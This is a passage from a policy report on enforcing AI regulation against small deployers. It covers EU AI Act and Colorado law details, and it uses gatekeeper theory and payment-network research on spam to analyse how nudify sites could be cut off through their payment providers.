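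| Ban on systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The high-risk duties will start to apply in practice more slowly than these dates suggest. If a type of system was lawfully on sale before the start date, the duties do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. A garden centre that subscribes in 2029 to a tool unchanged since 2027 would seem to have no duties to its applicants under these provisions, though discrimination and data protection law would still apply.

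Besides sites that advertise undressing, the ban covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. That could include the general photo editors and face-swap apps that appear in lists of the "best" undressing tools. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such images.

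### Who inspects, and what they can fine

National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that already checks the safety of toys and machines, supervise most deployers. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, demand a provider's documents, data and source code, order corrections and impose fines, and anyone can complain to them. The EU's central AI Office concentrates on general-purpose models, on products that the makers of those models build with them, and on AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff.

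EU countries had to name their authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had named both required types, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. Another 12 had named one or were still drafting laws, and six had named none. The nine have about a fifth of the EU's population, and Italy is the only large country among them. Lawmakers cited late appointments as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

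A named authority may still have no inspectors, and nobody seems to have published a count of those that do. Even the list of named authorities is open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute includes Denmark among the nine because of a Danish law that took effect in August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. The two sources may be referring to different parts of the Act. Spain is not among the nine, yet it has had a dedicated AI agency since 2023. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, from the law firm CMS, reaches a much higher number by counting every body with a supervisory role, and raises the concern that they will apply the rules differently.

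The Act's maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized firms, broadly those with fewer than 250 staff. For ordinary breaches only, the 2026 amendments extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", which a Council of the EU paper describes as companies with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. If the garden centre firm turns over €2 million a year, its maximum fine for mishandling the hiring tool is €60,000 rather than €15 million.

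The same rule keeps fines low for breaking the ban on nudify tools. Lakatos estimates that the average nudify site takes in about $420,000 a year. If its operator counts as a small firm, the maximum fine is 7% of that, about $29,000, or 26 days of revenue. An authority can also order the system off the market, and prosecutors can use criminal law, but both must first find the operator.

### Should small firms be exempt?

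An independent audit costs roughly the same whether the employer is large or small. If it costs $20,000, a chain that hires 2,000 people a year pays $10 per hire, while the garden centre pays $2,000 for each of its ten seasonal jobs and would do better to read the applications itself. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), from ACT, a trade group for small developers, likewise reports that the group's members considered the AI Act's high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies.

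A small employer's audit also reveals very little, because a single choice can make the same tool look biased or fair. If 200 men and 200 women apply to the garden centre and the tool puts forward six men and four women, the impact ratio for women is 0.67, well below the four-fifths line. If it had put forward one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 1.0.

Because the long tail consists of small firms, exempting them leaves the law covering only the large companies that regulators could have dealt with one at a time. Headcount is also a poor measure of the harm that software can do, since two friends with no employees can sell a counselling app to 50,000 people.

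Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required employers and other users of high-risk systems to run risk management programmes, assess the systems' impact every year and disclose algorithmic discrimination (Proskauer, *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*). Businesses with fewer than 50 employees had a conditional exemption. The governor, Jared Polis, signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In 2025 they could agree only to delay it from February to June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to take effect, Polis signed a bill that repealed and replaced it (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

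The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the yearly assessments and the general duty of care but keeps the notice and record-keeping requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Someone who loses out through an automated decision, such as one about a job or a loan, can get an explanation and ask a human to reconsider. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. He has said he will not enforce it for now, according to LawFuel, a legal news site. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the start.

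The small-business exemption remains. LawFuel reports that it now covers employers with 40 or fewer employees, down from 50, but advises checking the figure against the bill itself. If the figure is right, employers with 41 to 49 staff lose the exemption, while a 30-person garden centre firm keeps it.

Colorado would probably lose little by dropping the exemption now that the duties are lighter. An exemption makes much more sense for a duty that costs $20,000 than for one that requires only a notice and a promise that someone will review the decision. The EU does roughly this. Its notice and labelling rules apply to firms of every size, but small firms get simplified forms and lower maximum fines.

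### Checking by software

Inspectors could use software to check notices on thousands of public websites. The most useful evidence that such checks change behaviour comes from cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors for permission to track them. In 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb wrote software to find banners that broke EU data protection law, and sent more than 500 companies a draft complaint with instructions for fixing the problem. Within about a month, before any regulator had acted, the companies had corrected 42% of the violations. That is a good result from ordinary firms that had overlooked the rules, but 82% of the companies still had at least one violation, and noyb filed 422 formal complaints. These are noyb's own figures.

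Software could also check compliance with some of the AI Act's duties. A program can open a chat window and record whether the chatbot discloses that it is a machine, or download a picture and look for the provider's mark. Hiring notices are harder to check. The Cornell students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average when a search failed, and only 31% of the documents they took for audits were audits, because company websites contain many diversity statements and privacy notices that look similar.

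Software also can't detect whether an employer uses a ranking tool behind its careers page. As a remedy, Wright and colleagues propose covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and collecting the audits in one place and one format. A regulator that could also ask vendors for their customer lists could then find missing audits by checking those lists against the collected audits, without searching websites.

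### Building compliance into the tool

A supplier can meet a duty once for all its customers. If a vendor spreads the $20,000 audit over 500 employers, each pays $40, and their combined results make a large enough sample to be useful. New York City's rules already let employers pool their data with others that use the same vendor's tool, provided that each contributes its own. Some of the 18 employers in the Cornell study had published their vendor's report, so there were only 13 different audits. A pooled audit can hide one employer's bad results inside a good average, but for the garden centre it is far more informative than an audit of ten hires.

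Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that runs Local Law 144's tests automatically. They work for Eticas.ai, the auditing firm that built it. They had difficulty with unreliable data, the demographic groups the law covers and the impact ratio as a measure of bias. Their account is evidence that a supplier can automate the tests, but it doesn't show that more employers comply as a result.

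The AI Act relies more heavily on suppliers. A small firm that rents a chatbot should get one with a built-in notice that users are talking to an AI, and a firm that buys an image generator should get one that marks its output as AI-generated. More than 180 organizations, including OpenAI, have signed the EU's code of practice on marking. The AI Office must also produce a questionnaire, with an automated tool, for deployers who have to assess effects on fundamental rights. These measures are too new to know how well they work.

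A supplier cannot control everything a deployer does. The vendor of a hiring tool doesn't know whether a manager treats its ranking as a suggestion or rejects everyone below tenth place. Colorado's new law keeps both responsible by preventing developers and deployers from using a contract to shift liability for discrimination, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). A built-in safeguard also works only if the deployer leaves it in place. The garden centre has no reason to remove a notice that came with its software, but a nudify operator can download an open-weight model and strip out any safeguards its maker added.

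## How to tell which intermediary is a useful chokepoint

The operator of a nudify service can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model, but still needs a web address, a server and a way to take payments. The companies that sell these could refuse to serve the operator. Refusing does little if the operator can quickly buy the same thing elsewhere, and it does harm if the company turns away lawful customers by mistake. A regulator therefore needs a way to decide which of these companies to ask.

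### Kraakman's conditions

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should penalize people for failing to stop misconduct that they neither committed nor profited from. He focused mainly on accountants and lawyers. A company planning a fraudulent share sale needs an auditor to sign its accounts, so the auditor can stop the fraud by declining to sign. A gatekeeper is anyone who can prevent misconduct by refusing a service.

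Kraakman set four conditions for making gatekeepers liable, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
- Private companies have too little reason of their own to refuse the wrongdoer.
- Some gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers are available.
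- Legal rules can get those gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

He also counted the costs that fall on innocent people who deal with the same gatekeeper.

Nudify sites meet Kraakman's condition that ordinary penalties are not enough, since San Francisco needed a year and a half to serve eight defendants. They also seem to meet the condition that intermediaries have too little incentive of their own to act, because payment companies drop a crooked shop when its customers demand refunds, and nudify customers rarely do. Under Kraakman's conditions, there is no reason to enlist an intermediary against the garden centre firm, because an ordinary penalty is enough to make it check its hiring tool.

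Judging the other two conditions requires looking at the market. How reliably a gatekeeper can stop misconduct depends on how easily the wrongdoer can find another supplier, and until 2011 there was little evidence on that for any online trade.

### Following spam to the bank

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) measured which intermediaries were useful chokepoints for email spam. Spammers at the time were usually advertisers working on commission. Their emails linked to online shops belonging to affiliate programmes, which supplied the web pages, took the payments, arranged delivery and paid the spammer 30% to 50% of each sale. Nudify sites recruit affiliates in much the same way.

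From August to October 2010 the researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam. Their software visited the domains behind 98% of the links and sorted the pages by what they sold. They found 69,002 domains selling drugs, fake luxury goods or pirated software, but these were tied to only 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands.

The researchers then tried to buy something 120 times. Banks authorized 76 of the payments and settled 56, meaning that the money changed hands, and 49 of those 56 orders arrived. The team used a new prepaid Visa card for each purchase, and the card issuer gave them its transaction records, which identified the seller's bank. The 76 authorized payments went to just 13 banks. No programme received more than $277 from the researchers.

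The table compares three layers of the trade. Its shares are weighted by spam volume, so a programme that sent a lot of spam counts heavily even if it sold little.

| Layer | Share of the largest suppliers | Alternatives in 2010 | Replacing a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registrars | One had almost 40% of spam-advertised domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 a name in bulk, at once |
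| Web hosts | One had just over 10% | Thousands of hosts and millions of hijacked computers | From about $30 a month, on demand |
| Banks that take card payments for sellers | One had over 60%, and three had over 95% | Thousands of banks, but few willing to take such customers | Set-up fees and days or weeks of waiting |

The researchers could not buy from all 69,002 domains, so for the bank figures they assumed that every shop in a programme used the same bank. Their purchases support this assumption, with two exceptions.

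The researchers kept placing orders for four months, and many programmes still used the same bank at the end. They name nine that had moved. Six had switched to other banks on the original list, but three of the largest, which together accounted for more than half of the spam for these goods, had left one Azerbaijani bank for another that was not on it. The results are weaker evidence that banks are hard to replace than the researchers suggest, because they had not forced anyone to move, and a shop with a working account has little reason to leave. The three large programmes also found a new bank, though it was the only new one among the nine moves, so there seem to have been few alternatives.

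### Why a big market share can mislead

A service is a useful chokepoint when few companies supply it and replacing a supplier is slow or costly. Among the services the spammers used, only banking met both conditions. One registrar had almost 40% of the domains, but if it had suspended them all, the spammers could have bought new names from another registrar the same day for less than a dollar each. Spammers did switch registrars when one large registrar expelled some of them.

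Clayton, Moore and Christin (2015), in *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration*, reviewed about 15 studies of online crime and asked why criminals so often use the same suppliers. Sometimes they choose a supplier just because it is the cheapest. Persuading it to refuse them raises their costs a little and scatters them among its competitors, where investigators find them harder to follow. Sometimes they end up with careless hosts because conscientious ones have thrown them out. The criminals don't need that particular supplier in either case. The spam shops, by contrast, gathered at a few banks because most other banks would not knowingly accept them.

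A large share can also result from how the data was collected. PhishTank, a public list of fake login pages, contains about 40% of all such pages but every one that imitates PayPal, so researchers who use the list keep finding that PayPal is the most common target. In the spam data, one network of hijacked computers supplied 13.6 million of the 17.8 million domains. Its operators had invented most of these to pollute the lists that spam filters use, so a simple count of domains would have made the network look responsible for most of the spam trade.

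The same caution applies to findings about the suppliers of nudify sites. Lakatos found Amazon, Cloudflare and Google among them, but those companies serve millions of ordinary websites and would appear in almost any sample. Their size doesn't mean that a nudify site would struggle without them. Testing that requires finding out what the site would do the day after losing one of them.

### What a cut-off costs the operator

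Levchenko and colleagues judge an intervention by what it costs the people carrying it out and what it does to the target's business. They give a formula for the second of these:

business impact = replacement cost + revenue lost while replacing

They did not have exact figures for spam, but argued that the differences between layers were large enough for rough figures to be sufficient. Rough figures are also enough for a small AI service. Suppose one takes $1,000 a day, loses a single supplier, sells nothing until it has a replacement, and then gets all its customers back. The prices and delays below are assumptions, with the delay for payments taken from the "days or weeks" that spam shops faced.

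| What the service loses | Price of a replacement | Time without sales | Revenue lost | Business impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | $10 | 6 hours | $250 | $260 |
| Host | $300 | 1 day | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| Payment account | $500 | 14 days | $14,000 | $14,500 |
| Access to a rented model, with a similar one on sale elsewhere | $1,000 of a programmer's time | 2 days | $2,000 | $3,000 |

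Losing the payment account does about 55 times as much damage as losing the domain. If the service makes a profit of $400 a day ($146,000 a year) and its running costs stay the same when sales stop, ten closures of its payment account in a year would take almost all of that profit. An enforcer would need about 560 domain seizures to do the same.

These results depend on assumptions that an evasive deployer will try to change. If the operator has opened a second payment account in advance, the outage might last one day instead of 14 and cost $1,500. Spam shops had similar arrangements. When one of the researchers' cards had too little money on it, the seller promptly retried the charge through two other banks. A service that takes a quarter of its money in cryptocurrency would lose $11,000 instead of $14,500.

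The figure for the domain could be far too low. Booters that came back after police seized their domains had 80% to 90% fewer visitors at the new ones. If the AI service's sales stayed 80% down for a month after it moved, it would lose another $24,000, making the domain its most expensive loss. But some of the missing customers would be using a competitor. The formula measures harm to one business, while a regulator wants to reduce harm to the public, which may not fall at all if customers only switch services. Concentration also matters here because a supplier that serves most of the trade can cut off the competitors at the same time.

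### Losing a model

Windsurf, which sells an AI coding tool, is a real example of a lawful business losing a rented model. In June 2025 Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice that it was withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude 3.x models. According to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), it had some capacity from other firms that run the same models, but not enough. It stopped offering the models directly to users on its free plan and cut the price of a rival model from Google. By 16 July its paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model. Windsurf stayed in business with a worse product for some weeks, which fits the modest figure in the table better than a two-week shutdown would.

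Windsurf was a well-known company that other suppliers were happy to serve, but other model providers may refuse a deployer that was dropped for abuse. If that deployer then needs ten days and $3,000 of work to move to an open-weight model, the impact is $13,000, nearly as much as losing the payment account. A cutoff can have this effect only once, because after the move the deployer has the model's files and no model provider can cut it off again. A regulator could still press the company that rents it computers.

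Zittrain described the same difficulty with file-sharing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed software for swapping music and films. The ruling had no practical effect on the spread or use of such software, because people's computers could find each other without a central company. Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to programmers and ask them to build in controls that work after installation. The makers of open-weight models are in much the same position as those programmers.

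### What the supplier can see

Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away for simple and visible reasons, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and influence what it does. Most internet companies can only be bouncers. A domain registrar, for example, sees a name and a payment. That may be enough to turn away a site named for what it does, but the name of a general photo editor doesn't reveal whether it will undress people in photos.

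A card network sees slightly more, because each card payment carries a four-digit code for the type of shop. The spam shops mostly used the right code. All the pirated software that Levchenko and colleagues bought was charged under the code for software stores, and 85% of the pharmacy purchases under the code for drugstores. The researchers attributed this partly to Visa's large fines on banks for false codes. The network could therefore tell from the code that a shop sold software, but not that the software was stolen. A nudify site and an honest photo editor might well share a code too.

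A model provider could supervise the companies that rent its model, since every request passes through its computers, but it has to check those requests to do so. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear from the Singapore firm FoloToy, had told testers how to find and light matches and had talked at length about sex. The bear ran on an OpenAI model by default. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. The toy's conversations had been going through OpenAI's model all along, but the suspension came after outsiders had bought a bear and talked to it.

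The suspension was short. The bear went back on sale (eNCA, *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*), and OpenAI appeared to have restored FoloToy's access (Landymore, *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*). A short suspension can be a good way to treat an ordinary deployer, who wants to keep selling toys and can be made to fix the fault first, but it would be a poor way to treat a nudify site.

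### Who will refuse, and who can make them

A company that could stop the harm may not want to. Clayton and colleagues check for this last when judging an intervention, after checking that the concentration is real, that there is a structural reason for it, and that criminals can't easily switch to another supplier. They warn that the police may lack the incentive too, since an officer whose promotion depends on the number of cases solved does better to close 50 websites than to spend a year on the one company that serves them all.

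The law can also discourage a company from monitoring its users. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a message that allegedly defamed an investment bank, because Prodigy screened its bulletin boards for objectionable posts. Four years earlier another court had found the rival service CompuServe not liable, because it mistakenly believed CompuServe could not screen what its users uploaded. Together, the rulings gave companies good reason to stop screening, and in 1996 Congress overrode the Prodigy decision.

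Intermediaries also cut customers off for reasons unrelated to harm. Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude 3.x models shortly after news that its competitor OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power (The Decoder, *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf following OpenAI's reported $3 billion*, 2025). A regulator that relies on private refusals also relies on decisions like this one.

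If an intermediary is willing to keep serving wrongdoers, it is a useful chokepoint only if somebody has legal power over it. Levchenko and colleagues thought that pressing the spam shops' own banks would probably be too slow. The banks were in places such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, where selling the goods may not have been illegal. But most of the customers were in the West, and so were the banks that had issued their cards. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain types of payment to a list of banks. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases faster than the shops could open new accounts, whereas usually the operator moves in an hour and the authorities take months. The researchers expected political resistance, though American issuers were already blocking some payments to gambling sites. Starting in 2011, Visa tried a different version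 of the idea.

### When the screen is wrong

Kraakman's concern for innocent customers becomes pressing when an intermediary screens thousands of customers automatically. Suppose a payment company serves 10,000 AI deployers, and 1% of them are abusive. Its software flags 95% of the abusive deployers and clears 95% of the lawful ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive deployers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
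| Lawful deployers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 flagged deployers, 495, or about five in six, are innocent. The software is the same in both rows, but there are 99 times as many lawful deployers that it could wrongly flag.

If the company closes every flagged account and each deployer loses the $14,500 worked out above, the innocent deployers lose about $7.2 million in total and the abusive ones about $1.4 million. If a registrar suspended their domains instead, the innocent deployers would lose about $130,000. Payment accounts are a useful chokepoint because they are expensive to replace, but this also makes mistakes expensive. The innocent deployers probably lose more than these figures suggest, because they have not opened spare accounts.

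One way to reduce the errors is for the company to check again before it acts. A second check with the same accuracy, applied to the 590 flagged deployers, would leave about 90 abusive deployers and 25 innocent ones, so about one in five would still be innocent. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if the same misleading word on a website confuses both. A person who visits the site or buys something from it is a better second check, and Levchenko and colleagues needed only 120 attempted purchases to map a trade with 69,002 domains.

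The company can also start with a more suspicious group, such as sites that turn up in searches for undressing tools. If half of those sites are abusive, the same software flags one innocent site for every 19 abusive ones. But the search will miss abusive sites that advertise themselves as something else.

Some suppliers have no innocent customers. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) surveys the specialists who sell supplies to other criminals, such as stolen passwords and kits for breaking into computers. Clayton and colleagues describe a software house that supplied three quarters of the investment frauds in a study of online Ponzi schemes. Shutting down a supplier like that harms no innocent customers, but a warning letter will not persuade it to stop, so the authorities have to find it and take it to court as they would any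 evasive deployer.

### Six tests

Anyone proposing to press an intermediary should be able to answer six questions:

- Concentration: how many suppliers would have to refuse before most abusive deployers lost the service, and does the share reflect a real need for those suppliers?
- Replacement cost: how much money and time would a deployer with spares already in place need to get the service back?
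- Visibility of the harm: what does the intermediary see in the normal course of business, and would it recognize the harm without a complaint?
- Incentive: does the intermediary lose or gain by refusing, and does the law punish it for looking?
- Legal reach: can a court or regulator compel this company, or another one further along the same chain?
- Cost of error: how many lawful deployers would it cut off by mistake, what would each of them lose, and how quickly could they get the service back?

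## Payment networks

When Levchenko and colleagues traced spam shops to a handful of banks, few people had tried to shut them by closing their bank accounts. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks with risky customers, and that November companies whose products the shops copied began to complain about the shops in large numbers. Some of the same researchers were still buying from the shops, and *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports what happened to the sellers' accounts.

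### The five parties to a card payment

Suppose a student buys credits from a website. The student is the cardholder, and the bank that gave them the card is the issuing bank. The website is the merchant, and its acquiring bank collects card payments for it. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks.

The website passes the card number and the price to its acquiring bank, which sends them through the network to the issuing bank along with a code for the type of shop. The issuing bank approves or refuses, usually within seconds. Its approval, called an authorization, only reserves the money, which moves later, often in a daily batch, in a step called settlement.

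Many small merchants never deal with an acquiring bank. They sign up with a payment service provider, such as Stripe, which takes payments for many merchants under its own agreements with banks. The card network has no contract with most merchants either. It has power over the banks, whose contracts prohibit sales that are illegal in the customer's country. It can fine a bank that breaks the rules or, in extreme cases, stop it from taking card payments.

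If customers demand their money back and the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank bears the loss. Banks therefore treat some businesses, including pornography sites and online pharmacies, as high-risk, and many refuse them. Card processing may cost a high-risk seller 10% or more of each sale, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary shop. The bank also commonly withholds 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a seller that loses its account can lose all of that money.

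Losing a payment account costs more when the bank has been holding back part of the merchant's sales. An AI service that takes $1,000 a day loses $14,500 in sales and set-up fees when its account closes. If the bank was also holding back 10% of sales for 180 days, it has $18,000 of the service's money, and losing that too brings the total to $32,500. McCoy and colleagues say the sums at stake for the programmes they studied were often over $1 million.

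### How a test purchase leads to an account

An investigator can find a seller's bank by buying something with a card whose issuer shares its records, as Levchenko and colleagues did. Those records also identify the seller's account at that bank, so they show which account to close. The investigator has to appear to be a real customer, with a name, telephone number and internet connection that fit the delivery address.

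The owner of a copied brand can send evidence of the sales to the card network, which asks the seller's bank, known as the acquiring bank, to act. The bank must contest the complaint, stop the sales or face rising fines. Sellers were also fined, according to a forum post reported by Krebs on Security (2012). In the post, on a Russian-language forum, the manager of one drug programme wrote that Visa had begun fining merchants $25,000 for every domain that sold certain branded drugs.

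A test purchase costs a few tens of dollars plus staff time. The account stopped being used within 30 days of the complaint in all but a handful of the cases that McCoy and colleagues followed.

### What happened to 40 affiliate programmes

The researchers followed 25 programmes that sold drugs and 15 that sold pirated software. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders, and 30 banks processed the 429 that went through. They also learned the dates of about 170 complaints from brand owners and financial companies.

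The table shows what happened to the next order the researchers placed with a programme each time one of its merchant accounts stopped appearing in their purchases. The brand owners had complained about 48 of these accounts but not about the other 185.

| Accounts that disappeared | Number | Next order used the same bank | Next order used a different bank | No later order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
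| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| Drugs, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Drugs, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| All, no complaint | 185 | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| All, complaint | 48 | 10% | 69% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove programmes away from their banks. Only about one in ten stayed at the same bank after a complaint, compared with more than one in three without one. It is much less clear that complaints stopped anyone from selling. The difference between 21% and 18% is too small to support a conclusion, and the drug programmes were, if anything, slightly more likely to carry on after a complaint.

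The software figures look better, but the 38% is only six accounts out of 16, and it would have been 25% if two of those six programmes had found another bank. A failed order is also ambiguous, because some sellers had learned to recognize the researchers and refused their orders while still serving other customers. Brand owners also chose which accounts to complain about, and if they picked the busiest sellers, they picked those best able to find another bank.

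### Why the software campaign worked

The sellers' own messages are better evidence that the software campaign worked. In late November 2011, one programme's operators told affiliates that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. Within weeks, a forum member wrote that every programme of this kind had closed.

One large software company caused most of this disruption. It pursued every programme that sold pirated software and complained again whenever one opened a new account. A bank that accepted such a customer could expect trouble almost at once, so even banks that specialized in risky customers had no reason to take one. Before the campaign, four banks handled the payments of 13 programmes. Afterwards, the researchers' orders went to 11 new banks, and more of the orders failed. A banking crisis in the Baltic states hit one of the original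 four banks at about the same time, so the complaints did not cause all of the disruption.

Drug companies faced a larger and more profitable trade and complained about it less thoroughly. One medium-sized drug programme had one bank account in Mauritius and another in Georgia. After complaints in mid-November 2011, both went out of use within two months, and the programme opened new accounts at the same two banks. More complaints closed those accounts too, but the programme opened two more in China and kept selling.

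### How the sellers responded

Because a complaint needs a test purchase, many sellers tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen drug programmes telephoned customers to check their orders. Others blocked cards from particular banks or asked for a scan of a driving licence. These checks also drove away real customers. After one programme demanded photo identification from new customers, an affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Some programmes sold only to existing customers, although McCoy's earlier research had estimated that repeat orders made up about 30% of sales.

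Other sellers avoided complaints by changing what they sold or what they called it. A company could complain only about copies of its own products, so two software programmes stopped selling the products of the company behind the campaign. They kept their accounts and went on pirating other companies' products. Drug programmes replaced the brand names Viagra and Cialis with the generic names, which many American customers did not recognize.

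The sellers also disguised their sales. Most drug shops used the correct shop codes until Visa classed those codes as high-risk. Soon about half of the drug purchases had a false code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months of the study the share was closer to 70%. One software programme put its sales through the account of a car rental firm in Spain. However, disguised accounts are easier to close, because the disguise breaks the networks' rules and a complainant does not have to own a brand.

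Few sellers did well without cards, though they tried bank transfers, Western Union, cash on delivery and Bitcoin. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told readers of Krebs on Security that sales fell about tenfold because American customers would not use unfamiliar payment methods. He said the exceptions were frightened people, such as ransomware victims, and people determined to get a particular product, such as strong painkillers.

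Specialists later began selling card processing to counterfeit shops that had trouble getting it. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) reports that these specialists shared lists of suspected test buyers. An enforcer who starts test purchases today can expect similar resistance.

### How nudify sites take money

Many nudify sites appear to accept card payments. ISD scanned 181 of them and found the names or software of Square on 39, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. It also found the Visa logo on 19 and the Mastercard logo on 14. ISD did not check whether these payment methods worked, and some sites may display a familiar logo only to reassure customers.

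ISD traced payments more closely on 28 sites and found that the card option often led to a cryptocurrency intermediary. The customer enters a card number as usual, but the site receives cryptocurrency. Its operators don't need to open a merchant account, and a bank may see only a cryptocurrency purchase. Lakatos also found sites that took card payments through an intermediary.

Others take Telegram Stars, the messaging service's own currency, which users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, as did most of the nudify bots on Telegram. Both stores ban apps that make fake nudes, yet they process purchases of Stars and usually take a commission on in-app purchases.

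One site with over a million visitors a month recruits people to collect money through their personal accounts on payment apps. It advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. On the app, each payment looks like a transfer between two private people.

| How the customer pays | Whom the customer appears to pay | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Card, to the site's own or a disguised account | The site, or an unrelated business | The acquiring bank or payment service provider |
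| Card, through a cryptocurrency intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary, or the bank behind it |
| Telegram Stars | Apple or Google | Telegram, Apple or Google |
| Payment app | A private person | The payment app |
| Cryptocurrency, sent directly | An anonymous address | The exchange where the operator cashes out, if there is one |

Direct payment in cryptocurrency is the hardest to stop. ISD's scan found mentions of cryptocurrency on 24 sites, which is probably an undercount because some processors create a new address for each sale. But operators would have little reason to add a card form to a cryptocurrency payment if most of their customers were happy to pay in cryptocurrency. Losing card payments would probably reduce their sales, though nobody has measured by how much.

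A test purchase would work on these sites too. An investigator would only have to buy credits, not make a picture. If a purchase costs $20, testing all 181 sites every month for a year would cost about $43,000 before wages. If the money goes through an intermediary, the purchase would show which one. Because the intermediary also has lawful customers, the network should press it to drop the nudify site instead of closing the intermediary's account.

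The software company did this work month after month to protect its own sales, but nobody has that incentive to pursue the sites that make these pictures. The women and children in the pictures have no sales to protect, and they rarely know which site made the picture. A regulator or a charity would have to place the orders and complain again each time a site found a new account.

Anyone who complained could cite the card networks' rules. Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks to certify that sellers of adult content have effective controls, including documented consent from the people shown (*Protecting our network, protecting you*). A site that makes fake nudes of strangers cannot meet that rule. In late 2025, Visa began enforcing a specific merchant code for adult content, including AI-generated content, according to *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates* (Feebeck, 2026), an article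 from a company that monitors merchants for banks. A nudify site that passes as photo software is therefore breaking Visa's rules, wherever its operator lives.

Mastercard's newer rules against scams would help less. They require merchants' banks to check new merchants' websites for disguised sales before taking payments, which could catch a nudify site. After that, the banks must investigate warning signs within 72 hours, according to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*. The signs include scam reports from customers' banks, but nudify customers seldom complain. Visa says it has helped dismantle more than 25,000 scam merchants, but those merchants defrauded cardholders.

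### Pressure from the attorneys general

Card networks have little financial reason to look for bad merchants. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* reports that Visa and Mastercard earn about a tenth of a percent of each sale and lose nothing when a sale is fraudulent. A Visa executive testified that the company had not expelled a merchant in at least 16 years. He thought expelling them was pointless because online sellers would rename themselves. Mastercard keeps a database of merchants that banks have dropped, but one group of companies kept finding banks despite appearing in it 29 times. Both networks can act quickly when there is enough publicity, as they did in December 2020, when they stopped payments to Pornhub after a New York Times exposé about abuse videos on the site.

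On 22 August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 US states and three territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, pressing them to act against sellers of deepfake tools (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked how each company found and cut off these sellers, and asked for a commitment to do more. They wanted the companies to look for sellers without waiting for reports. They acknowledged that some payment companies had already acted.

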